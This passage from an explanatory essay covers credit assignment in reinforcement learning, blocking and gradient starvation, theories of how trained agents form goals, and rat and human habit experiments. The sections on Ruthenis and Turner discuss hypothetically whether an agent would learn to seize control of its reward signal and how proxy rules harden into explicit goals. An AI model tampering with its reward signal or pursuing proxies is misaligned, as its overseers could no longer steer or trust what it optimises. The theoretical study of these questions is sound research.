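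Holland's version credits rules instead of states, so a rule might post the message "door open" without opening the door and still receive the arm rule's bid. Holland's solution is for the arm rule to check the environment too. If the door is shut, the arm rule doesn't fire, and the false rule loses the strength it bid and receives nothing. This weakens it each time until it can no longer compete. Holland sets aside a harder case, in which a useless rule fires at the same moment as the useful one. In the simplest version, the arm rule splits its bid equally among its suppliers, so the useless rule would receive half.

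### Long delays

On a three-step chain, all these methods work well enough. On a ten-step chain, TD learning with a rate of 0.5 needs 10 episodes before the first state gains any value, and 19 before that value reaches 0.5. That is tolerable, but a rate of 0.5 makes estimates fluctuate when outcomes are partly random. An agent that instead averages all its experience equally, using a rate of 1/n on the nth visit, needs roughly 9,000 episodes to reach a value of 0.5, because the zeros from early episodes stay in every average along the chain. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) states that, in general, the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its initial errors can grow exponentially with the delay.

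Monte Carlo and basic policy-gradient methods credit the door pull in the first successful episode, but they also credit every other action in it. If the robot took 100 actions and only three mattered, the other 97 are strengthened just as much. This averages out eventually, since the robot also bumps into chairs in failed episodes, but longer episodes have more irrelevant actions and chance events to average out. A common compromise, the eligibility trace, keeps a fading record of recent states and uses each TD error to update all of them. If the record fades by half at each step, the first episode on the three-step chain gives values of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. A trace that fades this fast has practically vanished after a few dozen steps.

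The bucket brigade also needs about n repetitions for credit to reach a rule n steps before the reward. Holland proposed to shorten this with rules that stay active throughout an activity. His example is a "going home" rule, which remains active while other rules deal with finding the car and running errands. Because it is still active on arrival, it receives a share of the reward. On the next trip, it passes some of its strength directly to the rule that started the plan, however many steps lie between. The system must first find such a rule, which Holland left to a separate discovery procedure such as a genetic algorithm. *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* warned in 1987 that the bucket brigade might not reinforce long sequences adequately, and proposed a hierarchy of modules to keep every chain short. Two years later, *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*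 reported improvements from a variant that grouped rules into chunks and averaged credit backwards, though only in limited experiments.

RUDDER moves the reward instead. It trains a network to predict an episode's total reward from the sequence of states and actions so far, then rewards the agent at each step by the amount the prediction changes. If the prediction jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 as the cupboard opens, the robot immediately gets a reward of 0.5. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing reward this way leaves the best policies unchanged. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD learning with eligibility traces. It also raised scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards came late. It can still miss the action that mattered if a later state contains all the evidence of what that action achieved, because the network can base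 its prediction on the later state and give the action no credit.

### Why an early rule can keep out a better one

All methods that learn from prediction errors share another weakness, which doesn't depend on delay. Once an agent predicts a reward, it learns very little from receiving it. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and Leon Kamin demonstrated it in animals in the late 1960s. In a typical experiment, the experimenter pairs a light with food until the animal responds to the light, then presents the light and a tone together, followed by food. The animal hardly responds when it later hears the tone alone, although food followed the tone every time in training.

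Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a rule published in 1972. For each cue i that is present on a trial, the change in its strength is

ΔVᵢ = kᵢ(R − ΣV)

where R is the size of the reward, ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, and kᵢ is a learning rate that depends partly on how noticeable, or salient, the cue is. The cues share one error. If R is 1 and the light already has a strength of 0.9, an error of only 0.1 remains when the tone is added. With equal salience the two cues split it, so the tone ends at 0.05 and the light at 0.95. Had the experimenter trained both together from the start, each would have reached 0.5. The tone is just as good a predictor in both cases, and its strength differs tenfold because of the order of training.

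The rule describes predictions, but the same thing can happen to actions. In some designs, cue predictions influence actions directly. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated such agents in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*. The agents learn values for radio cues and use them to bias movement towards or away from places. A cue that has gained no value can't bias movement. In an actor-critic agent, the TD error that strengthens actions falls to zero once the critic predicts the reward, whichever rule earned it. Even without a critic, the factor 1 − π has a similar effect. If an old rule already makes the robot pull the correct door 99% of the time, a new rule that recommends the same pull gets a push of 0.01 from each success, compared with 0.5 when the robot was undecided.

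Classifier systems have their own form of the problem. An old rule with strength 40 that bids 10 will beat a newcomer with strength 20 that bids 5, and a rule that never acts can't gain strength. Holland partly corrects this by making bids depend on specificity as well as strength. With c = 1/8, if the old rule's condition fixes two details and the newcomer's fixes six, the bids are 10 and 15, and the newcomer wins. It can then act as an exception in the cases where the old rule fails. Holland points out that this also helps the old rule, which no longer loses strength through those mistakes.

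Neural networks trained on labelled examples show an effect similar to blocking. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it gradient starvation, after finding that the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the usual training objective, an example that the network already classifies confidently contributes almost nothing to further learning. Once the first feature it learns makes the network confident about the examples containing it, the other features in those examples get little or no training signal.

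*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined the effect precisely: one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proved that this happens in a simplified setting with two interacting features of unequal strength. Its experiments went further, using images of handwritten digits that the network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The images were coloured red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, far below guessing. A network trained on grey images scored 73%, so the shapes were learnable. When the researchers added a penalty on very confident outputs, the score on the coloured test images rose to 68.4%. The penalised network still learned the colour, but it stayed unsure enough to learn the shapes as well.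 (The researchers tuned all the methods using the test condition, so the scores are better evidence about the mechanism than about how well the remedy would work in practice.)

*Convergence Towards World-Models* extends this kind of reasoning to rules and goals. Ruthenis's agent learns rules while its world model is still growing. If the true source of reward is several causal links away, the agent will probably first model something nearer that usually accompanies it, and learn a rule for controlling that. By the time its world model includes the true source, the old rule has gained a lot of weight, and following it already earns most of the available reward. A new rule aimed at the true source would add little, so Ruthenis concludes that it could never displace the old one, and expects this outcome to be very common. In the juice room, the robot might go on opening cupboards with shiny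 handles even after its model can tell where the pouch is.

### What would undo the blocking

Ruthenis's "never" is too strong. Whether a proxy rule lasts depends on why it fell short of the full reward. In the light-and-tone example, food always followed the light, and the light's strength was only 0.9 because the experimenter stopped its solo training early. If both cues are always present from then on, the light will stay at 0.95 and the tone at 0.05.

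Suppose instead that the shiny handle has a strength of 0.9 because the juice is behind it nine times in ten. The robot's model then improves until it always signals correctly whether the juice is there. On one trial in ten, the handle is present but the model's signal and the juice are absent, so only the handle loses strength. On the other nine, the handle and the signal both gain strength from whatever shortfall that loss has left in the predicted reward. With a learning rate of 0.1 for each, the signal's strength passes 0.5 after about 140 trials on average, and the handle and the signal disagree on only about 14 of those. The signal's strength then approaches 1 and the handle's approaches 0.

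Deep networks can need far more disagreements than this. *Gradient Starvation* also reports an experiment on sorting photographs of celebrities by hair colour. Most of the blond people in the training photographs were women, but 1,387 of the 162,000 photographs showed blond men. An ordinary network classified 95% of photographs correctly overall, but only 40% in the group it handled worst. The exceptions made up less than 1% of the data, so they had little influence on what the network learned. Penalising confidence raised the worst group's accuracy to 83%.

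An agent that learns from its own actions also needs to explore. If the pouch is behind a plain door and the robot opens the shiny one, it learns that the shiny door was wrong but not that the plain door was right. Suppose such a conflict comes up once in 50 episodes, and the robot tries the plain door once in 20 conflicts. It will see the better rule rewarded about once in 1,000 episodes. As the old rule gets stronger, most policies also explore less, so evidence against that rule becomes rarer.

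Forgetting can reduce a proxy's head start even if the proxy always predicts reward. Suppose the light and the tone have strengths of 0.95 and 0.05, and both lose a tenth of their strength between sessions. The next session restores the total to 1 by adding the same amount to each, so the gap between them shrinks by a tenth every time. After 20 sessions, their strengths are about 0.55 and 0.45. But forgetting doesn't favour the true source over the proxy, and it may not even out their strengths in a neural network where one feature is easier to learn. In a two-feature example from *Gradient Starvation*, neither longer training nor weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, got the network to use the neglected feature.

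TD learning also predicts that an old cue won't block a new one that starts earlier. The agent's prediction is still low when the new cue appears, then rises when the old cue arrives. That rise is a TD error, which strengthens the new cue. The old cue even loses strength with further training, because the two together now predict too much. Researchers confirmed this in rabbits in 1987. The effect favours agents with good world models, such as a robot that saw somebody put the pouch away and so has a sign of juice long before any handle comes into view.

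Ruthenis also considers an agent without any such obstacles, in which slightly better rules always replace worse ones. In a correction to the post, Ruthenis concludes that this agent would probably learn to control the reward signal directly, rather than the juice that is the true source of reward, unless its designers found a way to put the signal out of reach. The agent could learn this because the signal is also part of the world it can model.

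## How reinforced rules might become goals

A robot with useful rules can open whichever cupboard its model predicts will hold the juice pouch, but it may keep fetching juice after the juice has turned bitter. Four accounts describe how such an agent could come to have goals, and they disagree about what those goals would be. All four are mainly theoretical, so the assumptions behind each step matter a great deal.

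### From a reflex to bids for plans

In 2022 Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, published shard theory, a theory of how human values form. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes a shard as an influence on decisions that is formed by reinforcement events and active in certain contexts. In its example, a friend's smile activates a person's reward circuitry. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and the person becomes more inclined towards friendship in similar situations.

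The theory makes three assumptions about the brain. Most of its circuits start out more or less random and get their content from learning. The brain learns a world model by predicting its own inputs. And it learns from reward, which comes from fairly crude circuits that the genes do specify, such as one that responds to sugar.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby and a juice pouch. At first, juice happens to reach the baby's tongue, and the sugar triggers reward. Credit assignment strengthens whatever the brain was computing just before, and after some repetitions the baby has a reflex to grab a pouch and drink when one is in front of it.

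Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict its surroundings and begins to track things it can't see. One day, when its world model places the pouch behind it, the baby happens to turn round. Seeing the pouch triggers the old grabbing reflex, the baby tastes sugar, and credit assignment strengthens both the turn and the grab. The baby now has a rule triggered by a concept in its world model ("juice is behind me"), whereas the old reflex was triggered only by seeing a pouch.

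The baby next learns a crude form of planning. A rule such as "if this movement is predicted to bring a pouch into view, make it" also leads to sugar, so reward strengthens it. The rule is easy to learn because the baby can already predict the results of its movements. It becomes full planning once the baby compares several predicted sequences.

Other rewards build other shards, and the shards can conflict. A baby that turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back towards the juice gets neither. Pope and Turner expect reinforcement to remove most of this dithering, leaving a planner that has to settle on one course of action. They describe this choice as bidding among shards. An active shard makes the baby more likely to carry out plans that the world model predicts will lead to the shard's outcome, and perhaps less likely to carry out others. Shards bid for whole plans,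 whereas the rules in Holland's classifier systems bid to act at the next step.

Some invented numbers show what this adds:

| Plan | Juice shard | Adult shard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl to the cupboard | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Crawl to the adult | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Crawl to the adult and point at the cupboard | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With only the juice shard, the baby would go to the cupboard, and with only the adult shard, it would go to the adult. With both, it chooses a third plan that would not rank highest under either shard alone.

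As with the robot's rules, whether this baby would pass the devaluation test depends on what the juice shard responds to. A shard that bids for a sweet taste will stop bidding for the juice as soon as the world model predicts a bitter taste, while one that bids for a pouch in the hand will continue. The theory allows both, so a shard can be anything from a habit to a goal.

### Why juice and not the reward signal

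In this story the baby comes to want juice, although a reward signal in its brain trained it. Turner summarizes this by saying that reward is not the optimization target. Credit assignment can strengthen only the computations that an agent runs. The baby's computations were about pouches, cupboards and arms. It had no concept of its own reward circuitry, so it had no thoughts about reward for credit assignment to strengthen.

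Suppose the baby later learns that pressing a button would trigger the reward signal without bringing any juice. The juice shard's bid for a plan depends on how much juice the baby predicts the plan will bring, and pressing the button brings none. A baby with a good enough model would also predict that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, so that it would fetch less juice in future. The juice shard would therefore bid against pressing it. Turner thinks this is roughly why most people don't want a wire in their reward centre.

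A common objection is that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the juice pouch is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who care mainly about it.

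Another objection cites proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest total reward. Those proofs generally require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly. A simulated agent in a small maze can do that, but an agent in the real world would soon kill itself. This also explains most of Turner's disagreement with Ruthenis, who concluded that an agent would probably learn to control the reward signal if slightly better rules always replaced worse ones. Turner's agent never tries many of the better rules, and once it has a juice shard it may avoid trying them.

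The argument depends on the agent learning about juice before it learns about reward. Large language models usually learn in the reverse order, because they are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. Turner has since conceded that he overlooked this in 2022. He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously as a system's main aim. He also limited the original argument to model-free policy-gradient training, so it doesn't cover agents that plan by searching for high predicted reward. Some critics think it doesn't cover humans or language models either.

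### Objections to shard theory, and the replies

Critics on the forum LessWrong complained that the theory starts with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another, without explaining how one becomes the other. If a shard is itself a small rational agent, the theory still has to explain how that agent arises. Turner answered that the crude planning rules fill part of the gap and that shards are best not thought of as fully rational agents, but he agreed that a substantial gap remained. The table above has the same gap. Adding up bids is easy, but the theory does not specify how a network trained in small steps comes to produce bids that can be added up.

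Critics also argue that genetic evidence fits badly with a theory in which people learn values nearly from scratch. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled twin studies of 17,804 human traits and found an average heritability of 0.49, meaning that about half the variation among the people studied was associated with genetic differences between them. Political and religious values are heritable too. Pope and Turner had reasoned that genes can't specify a fear of death, because the concept of death forms through learning and has no predictable location in the brain. The critics answer that genes don't need to locate the concept, because a variant that happens to build a brain that avoids death more reliably will spread.

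Turner replied that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, yet hardly anyone thinks the genome contains mathematics. Genes might change how fast a brain region learns or how its neurons first connect, and learning could turn those differences into different abilities or values. The reply answers the point about heritability fairly well, especially since genes could also change how rewarding sugar or other people's company is. It does less to explain why the twin studies also find that growing up in the same family usually has very little effect on how similar people become. Siblings share many of the experiences that, according to the theory, should build similar shards.

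Others objected that most of what is true in shard theory is old. Much of it was already in multi-agent models of the mind and in active inference, a theory in which the brain acts to make its predictions come true. Neuroscientists had also described bidding in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Regions of its brain each send a signal for one behaviour, such as fleeing or mating, to the striatum, which lets the strongest signal through. Pope and Turner did start from existing theories of prediction and reinforcement, as CHAI notes. The commenter who pointed out the lamprey parallel thought it made shard theory more likely to be broadly correct. If the objection is right, it makes the theory less original but does not count against its central mechanism.

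### A search that works out what the rules were for

Ruthenis proposed a longer sequence in *Value Formation* (2022). Early in training, each rule contains its own knowledge, so a circuit that detects cats and a circuit that detects mice share no information. But a cat nearby changes the chance of seeing a mouse. Combining the rules' knowledge improves prediction, and the agent develops one shared world model. Rules also conflict, so the agent develops a common channel that carries a number for how strongly each rule is activated.

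Ruthenis then assumes that the environment becomes too complicated for fixed rules, and that training therefore produces a general-purpose search. This search works like the juice robot's search for a way to get the pouch into its gripper, but it can accept any problem stated as target values for variables in the world model.

The search needs something to give it problems to solve. Training could in principle set it to maximise reward, but Ruthenis thinks this is unlikely. The world model may not represent the source of reward, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. Training also makes only small changes that help immediately, whereas a complete representation of the reward would take many changes to build, and the search would contribute nothing until it was finished. Finally, the existing rules contain useful knowledge that isn't in the world model, and the agent would lose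 that knowledge if the search replaced them.

It is easier to let the rules use the search, and Ruthenis describes three ways they can do this. They can set its inputs, as when pain makes a person think only about how to stop it. They can bias the process, as when fear makes a person avoid considering a whole class of plans. They can also override the output, as when someone jumps back from a threat before finishing a thought.

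At this stage, the search uses the rules' outputs but has no information about why the rules fire. Ruthenis expects training to favour agents whose search can work this out. The search can record when each rule fires and what follows, or run the rules on imaginary situations and record their outputs. In the juice room, it might find that the rules for turning, opening doors and reaching all tend to end with a pouch in the gripper. It can then adopt that outcome as a target and find routes that no rule covers, such as asking a person to pass the pouch.

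The recovered target is whatever the rule's mechanism controls, which may not be what the reward measured. If reward strengthened a door-opening rule because juice was usually behind the door, the search may identify open doors, rather than juice, as the rule's target, which would turn a proxy into an explicit goal.

The last stage, which Ruthenis calls value compilation, merges the recovered goals. Suppose a man grew up liking expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection he decides that he valued status all along, and from then on he would happily exchange both for a yacht and champagne. The new goal replaces the old ones, even where they would lead him to choose differently.

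When goals don't merge, the search has to trade them off by minimizing the total activation of the rules. Suppose a robot's charging rule gains 1 unit of activation for every 10% missing from the battery, and its juice rule has an activation of 4 until the robot holds a pouch. Fetching juice now would leave the battery at 50%, for a total of 5 + 0 = 5. Charging first would leave the battery full but the robot without juice, for a total of 0 + 4 = 4, so the robot charges. Ruthenis admits to having found no compact general method for resolving such conflicts.

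The order in which rules merge affects the goal they form. A person might like looking at pictures of spiders, like reading about them, and panic when one is close. In a country with few spiders, this person may merge the two likings into "I like spiders" and later, after moving somewhere with more spiders, treat the panic as a nuisance to suppress. Someone who experienced all three reactions together might have developed a mild interest at best. Merged goals can also separate into their original parts. A believer who loses faith may remember that religion offered purpose and company, and look for both elsewhere.

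In a comment on the post, Turner argues that the search probably grows out of the rules' own planning machinery, so he sees no reason why the rules should later lose control of it. He also doubts that the rules would stay so opaque. An agent that learns to predict its own future states would learn to predict its own rules too, much as people know they will stop and stare at the doughnuts on the way out of a shop. Ruthenis replied that predicting a rule's effects from outside still doesn't reveal what the rule is for.

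It is also unclear which rules should count as hints about goals. A rule for folding blankets looks like a skill, and it would be odd for an agent to conclude that it valued folded blankets. Ruthenis accepts this conclusion but expects such a weak rule to have almost no influence on the final result.

### A learned value for each concept

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work on the brain influenced Pope and Turner, puts less weight on separate rules. In his account, one large part of the brain learns a world model and produces thoughts, including ideas for plans. A learned value function scores each thought. If the score is high, the thought persists and the person acts on it; otherwise another thought replaces it. Innate circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the rewards that train the value function.

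When a baby finds juice better than expected, credit assignment raises the value of the concepts that were active at the time, especially "juice". Later thoughts that include juice score higher. In a simplified version, the score of a plan is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose juice has a value of 3, crawling across the room has a value of −1, and pushing a stool to the counter and climbing it has a value of −2. Crawling to juice in the cupboard scores 3 − 1 = 2, and climbing up to juice on the counter scores 3 − 2 = 1. The climbing plan appeals to the baby at once because it includes juice, even if the baby has never climbed the stool before.

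If the baby then tastes bitter juice and the concept's value falls to −1, the two plans score −2 and −3, and the baby abandons both. Like the successor representation, this arrangement stores the value of something separately from how to get it. A baby that learned only that juice is bad in one particular room would adapt much less well, so adaptation depends heavily on which concept loses value.

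If the score is a simple sum, the arithmetic is the same as adding up shards' bids. The accounts differ more on where value resides. Shard theory spreads it over many context-dependent influences, whereas Byrnes has one value function that can score any thought the world model produces. His account also allows an agent to want reward itself, because once the agent has a concept of its own reward signal, credit assignment can attach value to that concept. Byrnes thinks the agent would probably develop some desire for the signal, but that this desire would not inevitably dominate its other desires.

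People also change what they want without receiving any reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx gives the example of wanting a doughnut, reading that it has 600 calories, and wanting it less. In de Font Reaulx's version of reinforcement learning, a hidden quantity determines what things are worth, and each reward is evidence about it. A label can also be evidence, so inference can change the value directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent both learns from reward and should maximise it, is a special case. De Font Reaulx uses "value" to mean only a quantity in the mind that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. The theory therefore doesn't require real values in the world, and someone could organise their life around holiness even if nothing were holy.

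### Goals that shape the description of the world

The accounts so far start with a world model and then explain how some of its contents become desirable. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, suggest instead that an agent's goals and its way of describing the world form together. They took the idea partly from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects as "cups" because they all serve the purpose of drinking.

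One theory defines goals in terms of experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions. A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over experiences, and a goal is a ranking of these distributions. If two distributions rank equally, the agent can treat them as the same. A group of equally ranked distributions is called a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

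In the paper's example, six routes lead from your home to the park. If you care only about reaching the park, all six belong in one group. If you also want coffee on the way, you need two groups, routes that pass the café and routes that don't. The new goal changes which differences between the routes matter. Similarly, a baby that wants any drink can treat juice and water as the same, while one that wants juice has to tell them apart.

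To learn, the agent changes its policy so that its experiences move towards a better telic state. The theory measures how far it has to go with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. If the robot now gets juice on a fraction q of its attempts, the distance to a telic state in which it gets juice on a fraction p is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

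For q = 0.2 and p = 0.8, D is 0.83. Suppose the robot can change by at most 0.3 at a time, which puts the 80% state out of reach. Amir and colleagues have the agent revise its goal by inserting a new telic state as far towards the original one as it can get in one step. Here that is a success rate of about 55%, at a distance of 0.3. From there, the distance to 80% is about 0.14, so the robot can reach it in a second step.

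The paper uses this to explain how an agent might choose its goals. If the agent chose them for their value, it would already need a goal to determine that value, and justifying that goal by a higher preference would lead to an infinite regress. The paper instead proposes that the agent prefer goals whose telic states it can reach. At the start of a chess game, "checkmate the king" gives a player little guidance, whereas "develop your pieces and control the centre" suggests definite moves.

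This account is useful for explaining how an agent might refine a goal, but it explains less about where a first goal comes from. The procedure takes the agent's current goal as an input, and the account leaves aside how the agent learns a model of its environment. Latent learning is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that goals decide which differences an agent represents. Blodgett's rats learned a maze before there was any food in it, so they must have kept distinctions that were useless for getting food at the time. The theory can allow for this if the rats had a general model of the maze as well as telic states, but then their description of the world would not depend entirely on their goals.

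### Does an agent need one overall goal?

Ruthenis expects strong pressure towards a single goal, or at least a short list of compatible ones. Consulting a long list of separate goals takes time, and rules that depend on familiar cues fail in unfamiliar places where an abstract goal would still apply. The most formal reason is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose everything through a series of trades, each of which it wants to make.

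Suppose an agent prefers water to juice, milk to water, and juice to milk, and will pay one coin to exchange a drink for one it prefers. It starts with juice and ten coins. A trader sells it water for the juice and a coin, then milk for the water and a coin, then juice for the milk and a coin. The agent now has juice again, but only seven coins. After three such rounds it has one coin left, although every trade gave it a drink it preferred. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent with a consistent ranking, say milk first, then water, then juice, would pay at most two coins and then stop.

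Preferences that depend on context are harder to exploit than they look. Suppose an agent prefers juice in the kitchen and milk in the garden. In each place, it values the preferred drink at two coins more than the other. A trader at the door charges one coin per exchange, so after five trips out and back the agent has paid ten coins. But if it drinks something in each place, it has also gained 10 × 2 = 20 coins' worth of enjoyment, so it comes out ahead. It loses only if it cares about which drink it holds when the day ends and its preferences keep switching anyway.

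More broadly, Turner says in his comment that he does not think the theorems about consistent preferences imply that a capable agent must pursue one goal everywhere. An agent can use something like an exchange rate to choose between diamonds and ice cream without trying to fill the universe with the best mixture of the two. He also does not think an agent needs a single goal to act in unfamiliar places, since broad shards such as "go home" or "make people happy" would still apply there.

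Training removes an inconsistency only if it loses reward during training. If no trader ever appears, the cyclical preferences lose no reward and training has no reason to change them. If a trader appears once in 10,000 episodes and takes three coins, the average loss is 0.0003 coins per episode. If checking every choice against a single ranking slowed the agent down enough to reduce its earnings by 0.01 coins per episode, the inconsistent agent would earn more. But dithering between the juice and the adult wastes time whenever both are in the room, so training should remove it quickly. On this reasoning, an agent becomes consistent about the conflicts it often meets and can remain inconsistent about the rest.

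Ruthenis's partial answer is that value compilation happens while the agent thinks and doesn't need a trader. An agent that can predict its own behaviour might foresee the loss and change its preferences in advance, but only if the loss conflicts with a goal that is already active. If the rules that favour coins are active only in shops, the agent may have no such goal while it is in the garden. Ruthenis also allows that some rules may block the merging, and suggests that this is how some people keep firm moral rules even when breaking one would serve the rule's purpose.

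### Predictions on which the accounts differ

- Let a trained agent think for a long time without further reward. Ruthenis predicts that its goals will merge and become more abstract, and that it will accept substitutes for things it used to want. Shard theory predicts that many separate, context-dependent influences will remain.
- Disable the original juice rules in an agent that can search. If Ruthenis is right and the agent has already worked out a goal from those rules, it will go on pursuing juice. If the search still depends on the rules' bids, it will stop.
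- Make juice bitter, then offer the agent a new way to get it in a new place. Byrnes's account predicts that it will lose interest at once, provided the bad taste has changed the value of juice in general. Under shard theory, the result depends on which shards the new place activates and whether they respond to taste.
- Offer reward without juice to an agent that learned to fetch juice before it knew about reward. Turner predicts that it will usually choose the juice. Byrnes expects the reward signal to have some attraction of its own.
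- Give an agent a new goal in an unchanged environment. Amir and colleagues predict that it will start to group its experiences differently, and that brain areas thought to represent facts will also carry information about preferences. The other accounts would let most of the world model stay as it was.

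## Evidence from animals, infants and adults

The accounts of goal formation all describe an order in which an agent learns things, and experiments can check parts of that order. For example, researchers can control what a rat learns about a maze before it finds food there, or film a baby over the weeks when it begins to pull a cloth to get a toy. Many of these experiments are versions of the devaluation test or the route test.

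### Rats in mazes and at levers

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known experiment on latent learning in 1930. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. Rats that found food at the end every day made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found food improved only a little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. The next day, these rats made about as few errors as the rats that had found food every day.

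Like Blodgett's earlier result, this rules out the theory that reward must strengthen each correct turn before a rat will take it. In a simple TD learner, the first turn would gain no value until the fourteenth meal. But the result doesn't show that the rats planned. If ten days of wandering had given them a successor representation, one meal would be enough to change the value of every turn. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models latent learning this way. The slight improvement of the unfed rats suggests that something other than food, perhaps getting out of the maze, worked as a weak reward.

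Learning without reward still needs a teaching signal, and dopamine may provide it. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in two parts of the rat striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. The rats first experienced pairs of neutral cues, then learned that one cue in a pair predicted reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as the reward. This suggests that dopamine may help to train a world model, in addition to acting as the brain's version of the TD error, which is how neuroscientists usually treat it.

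In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson made an outcome worse, where Tolman and Honzik had made one better. Their hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then made some rats sick after they ate the earned pellets and others sick after they ate the free ones. When the rats got the lever back, those that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free ones. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill, and the rats couldn't have learned anything new from the food during the test, because none arrived. A rat that had stored only a tendency to press, or only a value for pressing, would have kept pressing as before. These rats must have known which food the lever produced and used what that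 food was now worth to them.

Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less when the pellets became unpleasant, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually strengthens a direct link from the lever to pressing, until the rat no longer needs to consider the food.

These rats' behaviour was goal-directed at first and then became habitual, whereas the accounts of goal formation describe reflexes developing into goals. The two sequences are compatible, because an adult rat can already learn what its actions produce before the experiment begins, and the experiment doesn't show how it gained that ability. But the experiment does suggest that an agent may pursue an outcome for a while and then keep only the rule, so goals needn't be the end point of learning.

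### Attempts to produce habits in adults

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of practice in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not.

For years this was the only such demonstration in healthy adults. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce another in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. They made outcomes worthless in several ways. In one task they disconnected the electrode that had delivered shocks to one wrist, and in another they announced a stock market crash that had wiped out some of the coins people were collecting. The last two experiments copied Tricomi's procedure closely.

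| Task | People | Training compared | Did more training make people less sensitive to devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | No clear effect (p = 0.06), and the most and least trained groups did not differ |
| Press keys for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | No |
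| Press keys for snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | No |
| Press keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | No |

Most people adjusted at once. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the live one. In the snack experiments, people still pressed somewhat for food they no longer wanted, but they did so about as much after one day of training as after three.

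Small differences in procedure might explain the failures to repeat Tricomi's result. De Wit's teams reminded people every day that they needn't press for food they didn't want, whereas Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day. Her three-day group had heard it two days before the test, so they could have kept pressing because they had forgotten it rather than out of habit. Tricomi also ran her experiment in a noisy brain scanner, and stress may favour habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that, in rats, a choice between two responses during training can prevent habits from forming. Most of their own tasks offered such a choice.

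Later researchers disagreed about why some people keep pressing. Some proposed that nearly everyone forms a full-strength habit in the first session, so further training can't strengthen it. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues instead that these presses weren't habits. Researchers can't force people to eat until a snack is worthless to them, and participants may be unsure whether the task is still to win food. This study used money instead, again found no effect of training, and attributed the apparent habits to faulty devaluation. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) found that another test works no better. That test reverses the link between action and outcome, so that a response now prevents the reward.

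Practice does have a measurable effect when people have to answer quickly. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants switched between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practised more. Overtraining biased them towards the more practised set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds. This fits one of de Wit's suggestions, that healthy adults form stronger rules with practice but can usually override them. If so, the devaluation test measures which influence controls the response, and a person can pass it despite having a strong habit.

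Outside the laboratory, the override seems to fail more often. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. They also cite a diary study in which a new habit took an average of 66 days to form, far longer than the training in any of their own experiments.

### A teaching signal that ignores reward

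If a habit survives when its outcome loses its worth, it may never have stored a value. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits grow through repetition alone. In a simple version of the idea, H is the strength with which a situation predicts an action, between 0 and 1. Each time the agent takes the action,

H ← H + α(1 − H)

and the strengths of the actions it didn't take shrink towards 0. The term 1 − H is the action prediction error, which is large when the action was unexpected in that situation. Reward doesn't appear in the formula.

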